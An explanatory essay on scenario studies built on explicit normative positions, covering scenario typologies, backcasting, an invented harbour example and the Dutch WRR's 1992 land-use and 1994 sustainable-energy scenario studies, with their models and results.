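# Scenarios built on explicit normative positions: the Dutch approach, its use for long-run AI, and the problem of changing values

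## What does it mean to build a scenario on an explicit normative position?

A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future that its makers do not claim is the likely one. Governments, companies and research institutes write scenarios for decisions whose results arrive decades later, such as where to build, what to farm and how to generate power. The practice was about fifty years old when van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003) examined some seventy scenario studies in *An updated scenario typology*. They found so much variety that they assumed no definition could be the correct one, and they settled for a broad one: a description of a possible future, seen from some perspective.

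Many scenarios describe only what might happen, while others describe what somebody wants to happen. In a few studies, the researchers openly state several such preferences side by side and let the reader choose among them.

### One harbour, several kinds of study

Imagine a town with an old cargo harbour that earns a little less every year. The lease on the main quay ends in 2035, and the council must decide what comes next. (No such town exists, and the figures below are only for illustration.)

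A forecaster would extend the cargo figures and report that traffic will probably fall by a third by 2045. This forecast is a claim about what will happen, and anyone can check it in 2045. In *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), Dammers, van 't Klooster and colleagues advise Dutch government researchers that a forecast is often enough for the near term, that scenarios suit a horizon of roughly 10 to 50 years, and that anything much further out is speculation.

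The writer of an exploratory scenario describes a possible future without saying how likely it is. For a port town, one scenario might have a wind-farm company move its service ships to the quay, and another might have the last shipping line leave after a flood. The town council can test its plans against both, but it can't learn from them which future the town should want.

A normative scenario starts from a future that someone wants. For example, a councillor might want a harbour where people live and swim, and describe it in enough detail for the other councillors to see what it would involve. Backcasting then works backwards from that future to the present to find the sequence of steps needed to reach it. If people are to swim there in 2045, the contaminated silt has to be gone by 2040. Dredging takes five years, so the money has to be available in 2035, the year the lease runs out.

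*Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) traces backcasting to energy studies of the 1970s. The energy analyst Amory Lovins wrote of "backward-looking analysis" in 1977, and John Robinson coined "energy backcasting" in 1982. In the version Höjer developed, analysts check early whether the goal can be reached without structural change. If it can, ordinary planning is enough.

Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sorted all of this by what the user needs to know. They distinguished three questions, each with two subtypes, which Jansson and Terluin, in *Alternative futures of rural areas in the EU*, summarise briefly. Applied to the harbour, the scheme looks like this:

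| The user's question | Subtype | In the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | Forecast | Cargo in 2045 if present trends hold |
| | What-if | Cargo in 2045 if the council doubles harbour dues |
| What can happen? | External | A flood, or a wind company's arrival, whatever the council does |
| | Strategic | The consequences if the council sells the quays |
| How can we reach a target? | Preserving | Swimming water by 2045 with the shipyard still at work |
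| | Transforming | Swimming water by 2045 when the shipyard itself stands in the way |

Van Notten and colleagues use a different typology, in which two of the 14 characteristics are whether a scenario is descriptive or normative and whether its makers start from the present or from a future situation. They therefore classify backcasting as starting from a future situation, although they add that it is always normative in practice.

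The word "normative" is awkward in both schemes. For van Notten and colleagues, a normative scenario describes a "probable or preferable" future. The pairing is odd because most other classifications put the probable under prediction, and calling a future preferable requires someone to value it. Börjeson and colleagues meant something weaker. Kishita and colleagues explain (Höjer worked on both papers) that a normative scenario in the 2006 scheme shows how to reach a goal without implying that the goal is good. An engineer can work out how the harbour might handle 50,000 containers a year without caring whether it should.

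An explicit normative position, in that stronger sense, is an ordered set of preferences about what a future should achieve that a person could hold and defend against people who hold a different one.

### Several positions side by side

In these studies, researchers state several normative positions. They separately state their empirical assumptions, which are claims about how the world works or will develop, and which are true or false whatever anyone wants. They then work out what future follows from each combination of position and assumptions, without recommending any of them.

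Suppose the town council has split. One group puts jobs first, another wants clean water and room for birds, and a third wants homes that local people can afford. The researchers list each group's priorities in order. For all three scenarios, they assume that cargo falls by a third, the sea rises 30 centimetres and removing the silt costs €40 million. In the jobs scenario, the shipyard stays, with a subsidy, and the silt beneath it is left undisturbed. The town loses 300 jobs in both the nature scenario and the housing scenario, and the housing scenario also needs a higher flood wall because people will be living behind it.

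A councillor who dislikes all three scenarios can still learn from them what the other groups would lose under each one. People who put birds first and people who put housing first both need the same dredging, so they can vote for it together even if their reasons differ.

The researchers can also vary the assumptions. If cargo holds steady, the jobs scenario no longer needs its subsidy, and the other two cost the town more in lost harbour dues. A councillor who backed the housing only because the port seemed finished might now prefer another scenario, even though her values haven't changed. If the researchers had offered a single plan, nobody could have told whether she disagreed with its assumptions about cargo or its goals for the town.

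Two Dutch institutions have done much of this work. The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) is an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions that cut across policy fields, according to its *Task and position*. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) is the national research institute for policy on the environment, nature and spatial planning. It publishes scenario studies on request and on its own initiative.

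"The Dutch approach" is a convenient name for a family of studies rather than one codified method. The WRR began to develop the approach in 1980 and used it, for instance, in a 1992 study of European farmland. Dammers, van 't Klooster and colleagues, writing for PBL, state that there is no single best way to build scenarios.

Organisations other than the two institutions have also built such scenarios. *Herontdekking van normatieve scenario's* ("Rediscovery of normative scenarios"; Dammers, 2017) describes four futures for the Netherlands that the foundation Nederland Nu Als Ontwerp published in 1989, each based on a political philosophy. "Dynamic" followed liberal values, "Critical" social-democratic ones, "Careful" Christian-democratic ones and "Relaxed" libertarian ones. The society in "Relaxed" also kept revising its own values, which is unusual for a scenario of this type. The foundation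 presented the four futures in an Amsterdam exhibition with maps, designs and a computer game. Its message was that people could use such images to choose their own future.

PBL's 2012 Nature Outlook grew out of a dispute over nature policy. The cabinet had cut the budget, farmers objected to giving up land for a national network of nature areas, and people disagreed about what nature was for. So the researchers described four desirable states of nature. One scenario put natural processes first, another recreation, and a third sustainable use. In the fourth, people drew more benefit from nature and bore fewer of its burdens. Dammers, van Hinsberg and colleagues explain in *Making scenarios for nature policy in the Netherlands* that the scenarios were meant to show policymakers the alternatives, with strategies for reaching each.

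It is not always clear which scenarios count as normative. Van Notten and colleagues report that the makers of The Netherlands in 2030 had three descriptive scenarios ready when the responsible minister asked for a fourth, normative one containing current strategy. They regard her request as a constraint on what had been an exploration. Dammers counts all four scenarios as normative, since each describes a layout of the country that some people thought desirable. He therefore treats the minister's scenario as one of four normative positions, whereas Van Notten and colleagues label only that scenario, which represented the government's position, as normative.

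### Why state the values at all?

For years, Dutch planning agencies largely left values to politicians. Dammers credits their descriptive scenarios, backed by model calculations, with making policy measurable and helping officials judge investment projects. By 2015 two agencies had reduced their joint national study to a "High" and a "Low" scenario, partly because policymakers found four scenarios complicated and partly because calmer scenarios suited cost-benefit analysis. But he argues that descriptive scenarios hardly helped anyone put ambitions into words or find new solutions, and did little for public debate on matters such as air pollution or the loss of species.

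Dammers works at PBL and was urging a return to normative studies, so this is an advocate's history, but his main argument still holds. People disagree about climate policy partly because they don't know what will happen and partly because they want different things, and a better model helps only with the uncertainty.

It is also hard to keep values out of a scenario, and the values left implicit cause problems. Van Notten and colleagues concede that one can justifiably call every scenario normative, since each contains its developers' interpretations, values and interests. They still distinguish normative from descriptive scenarios, and describe most current studies as descriptive or "at most implicitly normative".

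Some value judgments enter a scenario through the choice of variables. If the harbour study reports tonnes and jobs but leaves out swimming, its makers have decided that swimming doesn't count, without having to argue for it. More value judgments enter through the idea of a good outcome. Jansson and Terluin compared seven scenario studies of rural Europe and drew several composite futures from them. In the "competitiveness" future, farmers in 2020 need 86% of the land they used at the start of the century; in the "cohesion" future they need 96%. A farming village may see the 86% as decline, while a conservationist may see it as room for forest. Labelling a future a "high road" or a "doom scenario" settles whether it is good before they can disagree about it.

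The assumptions that all the scenarios share can also contain unstated values. In *Spatial Scenarios As A Tool For Future-Proof Spatial Planning In The Netherlands*, Nabielek, Hamers and Kuiper present four PBL scenarios from 2023 for the country in 2050, all set after a transition towards a climate-neutral and circular society. Most readers will probably accept that goal, but none of the four scenarios starts from the view of someone who doesn't.

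### What judgment did to two scenarios of rural Europe

A stated position still leaves open what follows from it. Metzger, Rounsevell and colleagues (2010), in *How Personal Judgment Influences Scenario Development*, encountered this problem while building scenarios of living and working conditions in rural Europe for the European Commission. They held two workshops with about 15 policymakers, most of them from the Commission's departments for agriculture and regional policy. At the first, participants individually scored the importance of possible drivers of change, then discussed the results. At the second, they commented on draft findings. The team chose 2030 as its horizon because the policymakers saw little use in looking more than 25 years ahead.

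The team then wrote two scenarios. In "Muskateer" (their spelling, after "all for one and one for all"), people believe the public sector must intervene to secure equity between people and regions and to protect the environment. In "Marketeer", they believe free markets will solve social and environmental problems by making Europe more competitive. The team gave each scenario its own assumptions about policy, governance, the economy and technology, and treated changes in society and the environment as outcomes.

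At that point the usual procedure is to derive one set of results per scenario, but the team could find no neutral rule for this. For example, two well-known European studies had projected that farmers would abandon a good deal of land in unfavourable regions if farm subsidies ended. But New Zealand had abolished its farm subsidies in 1984, and after some difficult years little land there had gone out of use.

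Metzger and colleagues read each scenario once as a supporter and once as a detractor. The supporter of Marketeer expects farmers in marginal regions to cut their costs and compete, so that very little land falls idle. The detractor expects cheap imports, abandoned fields and high rural unemployment. The supporter of Muskateer expects jobs to spread to remote areas, while the detractor expects high taxes, uncompetitive farms and, again, abandoned fields. They call the distance between the two readings of an indicator its "belief range", and the ranges for the two scenarios overlapped considerably. Expected land abandonment depended more on whether the reader was a supporter or a detractor than on which of the two policies Europe had chosen.

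This shows that judgment can change a result, but not how often or by how much. The authors wrote all four readings themselves, drawing on the workshops and their own expertise, and did not quantify them. They also report that the market scenario seems to carry the greater risk of bad outcomes, because public money cushions regions in the other scenario. That may be right, but it is also a personal judgment of the kind they set out to expose.

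Their two worldviews also mix normative positions with empirical assumptions. A convinced egalitarian could accept the normative position that equity matters most but reject the empirical assumption that public intervention will deliver it. Supporters and detractors disagree mostly about empirical questions, such as whether cohesion funds work, whether bureaucracy stifles innovation, and whether growth reaches the villages. Some of their disagreement is about values, as when the detractor of Marketeer objects to environmental damage that its supporter would accept. Anyone who labels a scenario "pro-market" and reports a single outcome has assumed answers to all of these questions without showing the reader what they are.

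## How is a scenario calculated from a normative position?

The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy's *Ground for choices* (1992) contains four scenarios for farming and forestry in the European Community up to about 2015. The Council calculated each scenario from a different view of what the countryside is for and published enough of its calculations for a reader to trace the numbers back to the preferences behind them.

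In less than twenty years, the Community, which then had twelve members, had gone from importing its main foodstuffs to exporting them. By 1992 its farmers grew about 180 million tonnes of cereals a year, while domestic needs were 140 million, and it sold most of the surplus abroad with subsidies. One camp in the debate wanted production controls and guaranteed incomes so that people could stay on the land, while the other wanted free markets so that food would be cheap. The Council thought both camps were arguing about instruments, such as quotas and price cuts, and had forgotten the goals these were meant to serve. It set out to calculate what each goal would require if somebody pursued it seriously.

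The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose policy goals and express each as a quantity connected with land use.
2. Describe several normative positions by the priority that each gives to those goals.
3. Turn the priorities into numbers in a computer model, and solve the model for each position.
4. Compare the results with maps of the land that nature conservation would need.
5. Compare them with present and proposed policy.
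6. Draw up an agenda for policy.

The Council calls the positions "philosophies" or "views" and limits them to rural policy, partly because people thought the broader political philosophies in one of its earlier studies were caricatures.

It chose eight goals, each represented in the model by a quantity called a goal variable. Two goals concern farming itself (the highest yield per hectare and the lowest cost of production), and two concern work (the most farm jobs in total and the most in each region). The other four are environmental: the least fertiliser and the least pesticide, each measured per hectare and per unit of product.

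The researchers listed only goals that they could measure and link to land use in each region, and that partly conflicted with the other goals. A second goal that always improves along with the first adds nothing, and if every gain in one goal is an equal loss in another, there is nothing to calculate. Farmers' income isn't on the list, although it was a major concern of European policy. The Council assumed that farmers everywhere would use the same good techniques, which didn't fit with regional differences in income, so it fixed pay at the level of the wealthier member states, a choice it admits was arbitrary.

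### The limits that every position shares

Soil and weather are the same whether a scenario favours free trade or conservation. The researchers combined the Community's soil map with its climate zones, which gave about 4,200 types of land. They then ruled out land that was unsuitable for each crop. About 40% of the Community's area slopes at more than 15%, for instance, and about a quarter is too stony for mechanised grain farming. For the remaining land, they simulated the growth of wheat, potatoes and grass day by day over 26 years of recorded weather.

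Photosynthesis limits the yields in these simulations. Plants use light to turn carbon dioxide and water into sugars, and a field receives only so much light in a growing season, so skill and fertiliser cannot raise yields beyond that limit. Most European farmers were well below it. The Council estimated that yields could often rise by at least 30% even in intensively farmed areas such as the Netherlands and the Paris Basin, and could in theory quadruple in poorer regions on the periphery.

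The Council also assumed that all farmers would use the "best technical means", meaning that they apply only as much of each input as the other inputs need to take full effect, and waste nothing. Its agronomists described several families of such techniques. One is designed for high yields. Another uses less pesticide per hectare but gives a smaller harvest, by up to 20% for some crops. A third is meant to spread a small harvest over a lot of land, as with cattle on rough grazing. The model has 58 rural regions and leaves out their present differences in education, farm size and infrastructure, on the grounds that these would fade within the study period.

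Finally, the researchers fixed the demand for food before the calculation began. They prepared four versions, combining either free imports or self-sufficiency with either the present diet or a richer one containing more meat and dairy.

### Finding the best plan

The model, GOAL (General Optimal Allocation of Land use), uses linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when every effect is proportional to its cause. It therefore assumes that doubling the hectares of a crop doubles the harvest, cost and work. The model calculates how many hectares each region should devote to each technique. Many combinations will produce enough food within the limits of land and water, and the model finds the one that scores best on a chosen measure.

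An invented example with one region shows how this goes. The region must grow 100 tonnes of wheat, and it has two techniques (costs are in ECU, the Community's unit of account before the euro):

| Per hectare | Rain-fed | Irrigated |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 5 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Cost | 300 ECU | 1,000 ECU |
| Work | 8 days | 10 days |

With x hectares of rain-fed wheat and y hectares of irrigated wheat, the harvest condition is 5x + 10y = 100. The plan costs 300x + 1,000y ECU, uses x + y hectares of land, and provides 8x + 10y days of work. The cheapest plan is 20 rain-fed hectares, which cost 6,000 ECU and provide 160 days of work. The plan that uses the least land is 10 irrigated hectares, which cost 10,000 ECU and provide 100 days.

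Suppose someone puts nature first and allows wheat on at most 12 hectares. The cheapest plan within that limit uses 4 rain-fed hectares and 8 irrigated ones, and it costs 9,200 ECU and provides 112 days of work. Each hectare given up to nature has added 400 ECU to the cost. If she also wants 130 days of work, no plan meets both demands, because 130 days require at least 15 hectares. She has to relax either the land limit or the work target, and her order of priorities determines which.

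GOAL has the same structure with far more unknowns. In simplified notation, the researchers look for the hectares x that minimise the cost C(x), subject to T(x) ≤ t and G(x) ≤ b. A minimum, such as a number of jobs, fits the same form with its sign reversed. The technical limits and the demand for food are in t, and the limits on the goals are in b. Ideally, t contains only empirical assumptions and b only the normative position, so that a change of values alters b but not t.

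To find b, the Council used interactive multiple goal programming. In a "zero round", the researchers optimised each goal by itself. With free imports and the present diet, the Community could feed itself from 21 million hectares, a sixth of the 127 million then in use. Alternatively, it could produce its food for 70 billion ECU, or with 1.5 million tonnes of nitrogen instead of 11 million. No single plan achieves all three results.

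The researchers then set a limit on the goal that a position ranks highest and solved the model again. They checked how the limit affected the other goals, set a limit on the next one, and continued down the ranking. In the last step of every scenario, they minimised costs within these limits.

The procedure is interactive because a person decides after each round how far to tighten the next limit. Some of the published figures are therefore limits the researchers imposed, and only the goals left free and the location of farming are strictly results, as the Council points out. *Land use in Europe* (Van Latesteijn, 1999), a doctoral thesis by the project's secretary, concludes that the scenarios are "normative by definition" because somebody has to make choices in this procedure.

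### Four positions as four sets of limits

In the free-trade position, farming is a business like any other and belongs wherever it is cheapest, so the researchers minimised costs and allowed free imports. They capped nitrogen and pesticides at levels that hardly affected the result. They also required every region to keep at least 5% of its farm jobs, a floor they applied in all four scenarios even though a convinced free trader wouldn't have asked for it. Together, these limits raised costs by only about 1 billion ECU above the cheapest possible plan.

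The aim of the regional position is to keep farm jobs where they are now. Taken literally, this could justify any expense, so the Council limited the extra cost per hour of work preserved to the average agricultural wage. The researchers raised the minimum level of employment in each region step by step until they reached that limit. With the present diet, the minimum was 23% of current employment. This measure favours regions where many people now produce little, because the same percentage preserves more jobs in a larger workforce. The Council accepts this as consistent with that aim.

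A supporter of nature and landscape wants as much land as possible free of farming. For this position, the researchers allowed only environment-oriented techniques and looked for the smallest area of farmland that would meet demand. They then held the area at that minimum, reduced nitrogen and pesticides as far as they could, and minimised costs last.

The fourth position, environmental protection, is about clean soil, water and air, and farming may take place anywhere as long as it is clean. The researchers therefore minimised nitrogen and pesticides first and set no limit on land.

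The results below are for the present diet. Jobs are measured in manpower units, roughly full-time workers, and nitrogen use is the nitrogen that enters the farming system minus the nitrogen that leaves it in products.

| | Around 1990 | Free trade | Regional development | Nature and landscape | Environmental protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade assumption | – | Free imports | Self-sufficiency | Free imports | Self-sufficiency |
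| Farmland (million hectares) | 127 | 42.2 | 76.8 | 26.4 | 60.7 |
| Farm jobs (million) | 6 | 1.5 | about 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Share of jobs each region must keep | – | 5% | 23% | 5% | 5% |
| Costs (billion ECU) | – | 71 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 101.1 |
| Nitrogen use (million tonnes) | 11 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Pesticides (million kg of active ingredient) | 400 | 60 | about 100 | 21.2 | 33 |

The pesticide figure for regional development is approximate because it is the average of 1.3 kg per hectare multiplied by the area. There is no closely comparable 1990 figure for the costs, but the Community's farm output was worth about 180 billion ECU in 1989.

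Nitrogen use is 2.1 million tonnes in three of the scenarios, but for different reasons. Under free trade, it is a cap that the researchers chose because it cost almost nothing. In the nature and environmental scenarios, it is the lowest value they could reach after meeting the other conditions. Total use falls by four fifths in the nature scenario, but farming is concentrated in such a small area that each hectare still takes about 80 kg, close to the 85 kg of 1990. A conservationist would get very large reserves, but the farms beside them would be fertilized almost as heavily as before.

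The location of farming also changes. Under free trade it concentrates in the north-west of the Community. Under the nature position it moves to irrigated land in the south, where yields per hectare are highest, and nearly disappears from the Netherlands. The regional scenario spreads it fairly evenly. Regions that Brussels regarded as weak are strong under some positions, so whether a region is weak depends partly on what a policy rewards.

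### How much of the difference comes from the goals?

The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy reports that the outcomes differ by a factor of 2 to 7, and concludes from this that the choice of goals matters and that governments have room to choose. This conclusion is probably right for land and pesticides, but it is weaker than it looks for costs and jobs because the Council's range covers both diets.

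Costs run from 71 to 101 billion ECU on the present diet and from 102 to 145 billion on the richer one. Within either diet, the most expensive scenario costs about 1.4 times as much as the cheapest. The difference reaches a factor of two only between the cheapest scenario on the present diet and the most expensive on the richer one. The pattern is the same for jobs, which run from 1.5 to 2.2 million on the present diet and from 2.2 to 2.9 million on the richer one. A free-trade Community that eats more meat therefore employs as many farmers as an environmentally strict one that doesn't. The largest land area is 2.9 times the smallest on the present diet and 2.4 times on the richer one, so land use still differs greatly between positions.

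The trade assumption is harder to separate out, because the researchers ran every position with both diets but only with the trade assumption they thought consistent with that position. In the notation above, they changed t along with b. The free-trade and nature scenarios allow free imports, while the other two require self-sufficiency and so must produce more food inside the Community.

The Council knew about this and compared scenarios in pairs that share a trade assumption. Moving from the free-trade scenario to the nature scenario costs some 20 billion ECU a year. In return, the Community farms about 16 million hectares less, uses about 40 million kg less pesticide and has 300,000 more farm jobs. Since both scenarios allow free imports, the Council interprets the 20 billion as the price of environment-friendly farming. Moving from regional development to environmental protection, which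 both assume self-sufficiency, costs about 10 billion more and saves 0.7 million tonnes of nitrogen.

These comparisons are sound, but they leave out the dispute that started the study, which in 1992 was between free markets and jobs in the countryside. Costs rise by about 20 billion ECU from the free-market scenario to the rural-jobs scenario. The Council attributes part of the rise to the jobs and part to the extra food that a self-sufficient Community has to grow, but it doesn't say how large each part is, so readers can't tell from the table what it costs to keep farmers in their regions. Four more runs on the present diet, one for each position under the opposite trade assumption, would have separated the two.

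The Council could answer that trade is part of the normative position rather than a separate fact. A free trader wants open borders, and the environmental position rules out imports on principle because they would move the pollution to other countries. The link is looser for the nature position, where imports are merely convenient because food from elsewhere leaves more of Europe unfarmed. A conservationist who also cares about forests outside Europe might refuse imports, and then 26.4 million hectares would no longer be enough.

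The import volumes are also uncertain, because the Council based its numbers on a general impression of economic models of free trade whose results differed widely. Under free trade the Community goes from net exports of 18.9 million tonnes of cereals to net imports of about 2 million.

The sensitivity analysis in the same chapter shows that small changes in the technical data would move farming to other regions. When the researchers cut the cost of one arable technique by less than 10%, arable farming spread to every region except those on the southern edge of the Community. The pattern was steadier for nitrogen, where it took reductions of 20 to 50% to bring in new regions. The Council finds this encouraging because it suggests that governments can influence where farming takes place, for example through infrastructure. But an error of a few per cent in a cost estimate would change the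 regional pattern just as easily. The regional results, including the gloomy ones for Dutch arable farmers, therefore deserve less trust than the Community totals.

### Less land and fewer jobs, whatever one wants

All four scenarios need much less farmland and many fewer farmers than the Community had. The largest, regional development on the richer diet, takes only 91.6 million hectares, and no scenario on either diet keeps more than 2.9 million of the 6 million jobs. The WRR goes further in its short summary of the study, saying that policies not aimed at reducing farmland are counterproductive in every case.

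People with different goals could act together on this finding, as the harbour town's councillors could on the dredging. But a good part of the agreement between the scenarios comes from an assumption they share.

The Council's figures show this for jobs. Before running the model or ranking any goals, its researchers calculated what would happen if every region became as efficient as the best one already was and production stayed the same. Farm employment fell by 40% in the Community as a whole, and by as much as 80% in Portugal. The same is true of land, because when demand is fixed and yields are much higher, less land is needed.

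The choice of goals also matters here. None of the eight is to preserve farmland for its own sake, although the two that measure fertiliser and pesticide use per hectare favour spreading production out. Someone who values a cultivated landscape therefore has no goal variable to tighten. If the Council had included such a position, it might have found a scenario that keeps far more land in use, and the model could have calculated the cost.

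The amount of land the Community needs also differs from the amount farmers will farm. According to the Council, the Community as a whole has a surplus of land, but individual farmers usually profit from expanding, so when one gives up, a neighbour buys the fields and keeps them in production. The model leaves out these decisions by farmers. Metzger and colleagues' example of New Zealand also suggests such a gap.

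The Council insists that its scenarios are surveys of what is technically possible, not forecasts. That is hard to reconcile with part of its policy agenda, where it calls keeping the maximum number of farm jobs "unaffordable and impracticable" and wants governments to manage the decline instead. This advice assumes that farmers really will move towards the best techniques. There was some evidence that they would, since farm jobs were already disappearing at 2 to 3% a year, which the Council estimated would leave about 40% fewer in fifteen years. That trend is a reason to expect fewer farm jobs, but hardly as few as 1.5 million.

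Van Latesteijn is more confident. He grants that some of the assumptions are open to discussion but holds that any change to them would only make the results more pronounced. If he means that the results would move further from the present situation, his claim is inconsistent with the 1992 calculations. In those, a richer diet raises the farmland needed under free trade from 42.2 to 61.6 million hectares and the jobs from 1.5 to 2.2 million, which brings both closer to what the Community had. Both would presumably also move closer if farmers fell short of the best techniques.

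### What the model leaves out

The model describes an end state but not the path to it from 1992. It leaves out price changes along the way and institutions that might resist. The Council did not work out whether farmers, consumers or taxpayers would pay. It also left out glasshouses and intensive livestock farming, which need little land, so even the environmental scenario omits the pollution from Dutch pig and poultry farms.

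The researchers left out landscape and recreation for a different reason. They couldn't find a formula for either. They knew that about 1% of hedges and other lines of planting disappeared each year in the intensively farmed north-west, but they couldn't tie this loss to particular changes in farming. For recreation, the only usable measure was the number of overnight stays, which doesn't measure area in hectares.

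Nature conservation was too important to drop, since one of the four positions is about it. But its demands vary from place to place, since meadow birds need some farming and primeval forest needs none. The researchers therefore handled nature with a map, in the fourth step of the procedure. They started with areas that were already protected, added land that would enlarge or connect them, and then added land where valuable vegetation could develop. The resulting network covered 36% of the Community, at a time when only about 3% counted as protected.

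They then added up the hectares for farming, commercial forestry and the network in each region. Most regions had room for all three, often with a good deal of land left over. Shortages appeared only in parts of the Netherlands, England, Ireland and the Greek islands, and some turned out to be smaller than they first appeared. Under free trade, the southern Netherlands was 200,000 hectares short. But the scenario also had 314,000 hectares of extensive pasture there, and meadow birds can live with its density of about one and a half cows per hectare, so the researchers saw no real shortage, at least for those birds.

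The Council concluded that nature and farming need not compete for land, but its check was rough. It compares totals, so it misses cases where a region has enough land overall but farmers and conservationists want the same fields. It also leaves out towns and roads, which took up about 10% of the Community. The database behind the map had almost nothing on Germany and the United Kingdom, so the researchers filled the gaps with other maps and expert advice. The method also treats protected nature and farming as alternatives, although the Council concedes that many species live on farmland because of the way people farm it. The scenarios therefore can't show how a change in farming methods would affect those species. This matters especially for the nature scenario, where all the remaining farmland is intensively cultivated and irrigated.

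Van Latesteijn believes such calculations can discipline a political debate, as a "more or less unimpeachable authority" on what is possible. He doesn't expect them to close the gap between science and policy, and he thinks it would be very hard to trace their influence on any decision. His description of them as an authority fits the ceiling on yields much better than it fits the costs, which determine where farming goes and which a small correction can upset.

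Van Latesteijn is also cautious about using the method in other fields. It requires separating what scientists can establish from what politicians must choose, which is unusually easy in farming because so much depends on soil, climate and plant biology. The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy similarly observed in 1992 that nobody could calculate in this way when the Netherlands was "full" or what level of prosperity was "enough". Van Latesteijn expects that researchers in other fields will have to work out by trial and error where to draw the line, and asks them to begin by separating the facts that science can test from the assumptions and goals that it can't.

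## What if people who want different futures also disagree about the facts?

In the land-use study, the Council could use the same assumptions about soil and sunlight for all four positions. Two years later it studied sustainable development, where people also disagree about facts such as how much oil is left and how much pollution a forest can take. The central claim of WRR's *Sustained Risks* (1994) is that nobody can estimate environmental risks objectively or uniformly, so policymakers have to make explicit normative choices about them. The Council therefore varied some empirical assumptions between scenarios, as well as the goals.

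### Why the Council gave up on a single limit

In 1989 the Dutch government promised to achieve sustainable development within one generation. Many officials and researchers hoped to base the policy on the "environmental utilisation space", the amount of pollution and extraction that nature can absorb without lasting harm. The economist Herman Daly compared such a limit to the Plimsoll mark, the line on a ship's hull that shows how low it can safely sit in the water. If scientists could determine the limit for the environment, politicians would only have to decide how to share the pollution and extraction it allowed.

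The United Nations' *Sustained Risks* (1996), an English edition of the report's main chapters, sets out the Council's objections. A real ship has several load lines, for fresh and salt water and for different seas and seasons, and an ecosystem has far more variables than a ship. Scientists can repeat an experiment in a potato field but not on the climate, because there is only one. Estimates of raw materials are just as uncertain. The Council estimated that engineers could technically extract roughly 700 times as much aluminium as the commercial reserves of the day.

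The Council adds that complete knowledge wouldn't settle the matter either. One Dutch professor had calculated that the earth would have room for at most two billion people in 2040. Even if he was right, governments couldn't determine from his figure alone what population to aim for.

The Council treats both how much damage people should accept and how much oil lies underground as matters on which people can legitimately take different views. This is much easier to defend for the damage, because that is a normative question. The amount of oil is an empirical question, even if nobody knew the answer in 1994.

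### Four views of nature and society

Environmental policy can fail by allowing too much damage to nature, or by demanding more change than society can bear. How seriously someone takes each risk depends on how resilient they think nature and society are. To describe views of nature's resilience, the Council drew on the social scientists Schwarz and Thompson, who pictured nature as a ball on a surface. A ball in a deep bowl always rolls back after a push, while a ball on top of a hill rolls away permanently at the slightest push.

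The Council described four "action perspectives", its name here for normative positions that come with beliefs attached:

| | Belief about nature | Belief about society | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilizing | Resilient | Hard to steer, and forced change does harm | Little, mostly through better technology |
| Saving | Fairly resilient, but not if consumption keeps growing | People can live on less, but production methods change slowly | Consumption |
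| Managing | Robust within limits that need watching | Industry can change, but people's wants can't change quickly | Production |
| Preserving | Fragile | Willing, in the end, to change a great deal | Consumption and production |

All four perspectives assume that the present environmental risks are unacceptable. The Council also extended existing trends in a "reference scenario", but only for comparison, so no scenario represents the view of someone who is content with those trends.

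### Energy in four futures

In 1990 the world used 302 exajoules of energy (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). In the reference scenario, where neither scarcity nor pollution limits demand, energy use rises to 1,411 exajoules in 2040, mostly because the populations of poorer countries grow and become richer.

For each perspective, the researchers chose how fast energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of income, would fall. They also chose how fast nuclear power and renewable energy would grow or shrink, how much carbon dioxide engineers would capture, and how much oil and gas the earth contains. Coal supplied the rest of the energy. Population and the growth of income per person were the same in all four scenarios.

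Supporters of Utilizing accept both climate and nuclear risks, and rely on technology if fuel runs short. Supporters of Saving worry most about leaving too little for later generations, so they want simpler lives and more nuclear power. Under Managing, people keep their level of consumption but reject nuclear power in the long run, and invest in renewables, natural gas and carbon capture. Under Preserving, people phase out nuclear power, switch to renewables and live more frugally.

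| | 1990 | Utilizing, 2040 | Saving, 2040 | Managing, 2040 | Preserving, 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed reserves of oil and of gas (exajoules each) | – | 15,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Energy use (exajoules) | 302 | 1,183 | 625 | 1,042 | 484 |
| Fossil share | 86% | 87% | 66% | 76% | 63% |
| Nuclear share | 5% | 5% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Renewable share | 9% | 8% | 17% | 22% | 36% |
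| Coal use (exajoules) | 88 | 728 | 266 | 329 | 134 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions (billion tonnes of carbon) | 5.4 | 22.1 | 9.1 | 13.9 | 5.6 |

The emissions in the last row are surprising. Supporters of Managing refuse to accept the climate risk, yet emissions in their scenario are more than two and a half times those of 1990. Emissions under Saving, whose supporters largely accept that risk, are a third lower than under Managing because Saving uses much less energy. Managing also needs more than three times the cultivated area of Europe to grow the energy crops that supply about 15% of its energy in 2040. Someone who chose Managing to protect the climate might well change her mind on seeing this, and the Council hoped people would reconsider in this way.

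It is harder to say how much of the difference between the scenarios comes from the assumed facts. The effect of the assumed oil and gas reserves can be estimated roughly. Every scenario uses at least three quarters of these reserves by the end of the 21st century. If the world followed Utilizing but had only the smaller reserves, coal would have to supply another 7,500 to 10,000 exajoules over the century on top of about 78,000, an increase of 10 to 13%. Under Preserving, total coal use is only about 10,500 exajoules, so the larger reserves would replace most of it. The size of the reserves therefore matters much more in a frugal world than in one that uses energy freely.

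Energy use matters more for emissions. If Utilizing's energy use fell to Preserving's 484 exajoules and its emissions fell in proportion, they would be about 9 billion tonnes of carbon. Cleaner sources and carbon capture account for the remaining drop to 5.6 billion tonnes.

But energy use depends on how fast energy intensity falls, and the assumed rate is part wish and part prediction. In the richer countries, Preserving needs energy intensity to fall by 3.5% a year until 2020 and by 4.2% a year after that. This was faster than in any of the three scenario studies the Council used for comparison, although according to another study 3.6% was possible if energy prices at least doubled. The Dutch government's target was 1.7% a year. A supporter of Preserving wants people to travel less and accept less comfort at home, and also believes that they will. A sceptic may want the same thing but doubt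 that people will do it, and the four scenarios don't include a version in which people refuse.

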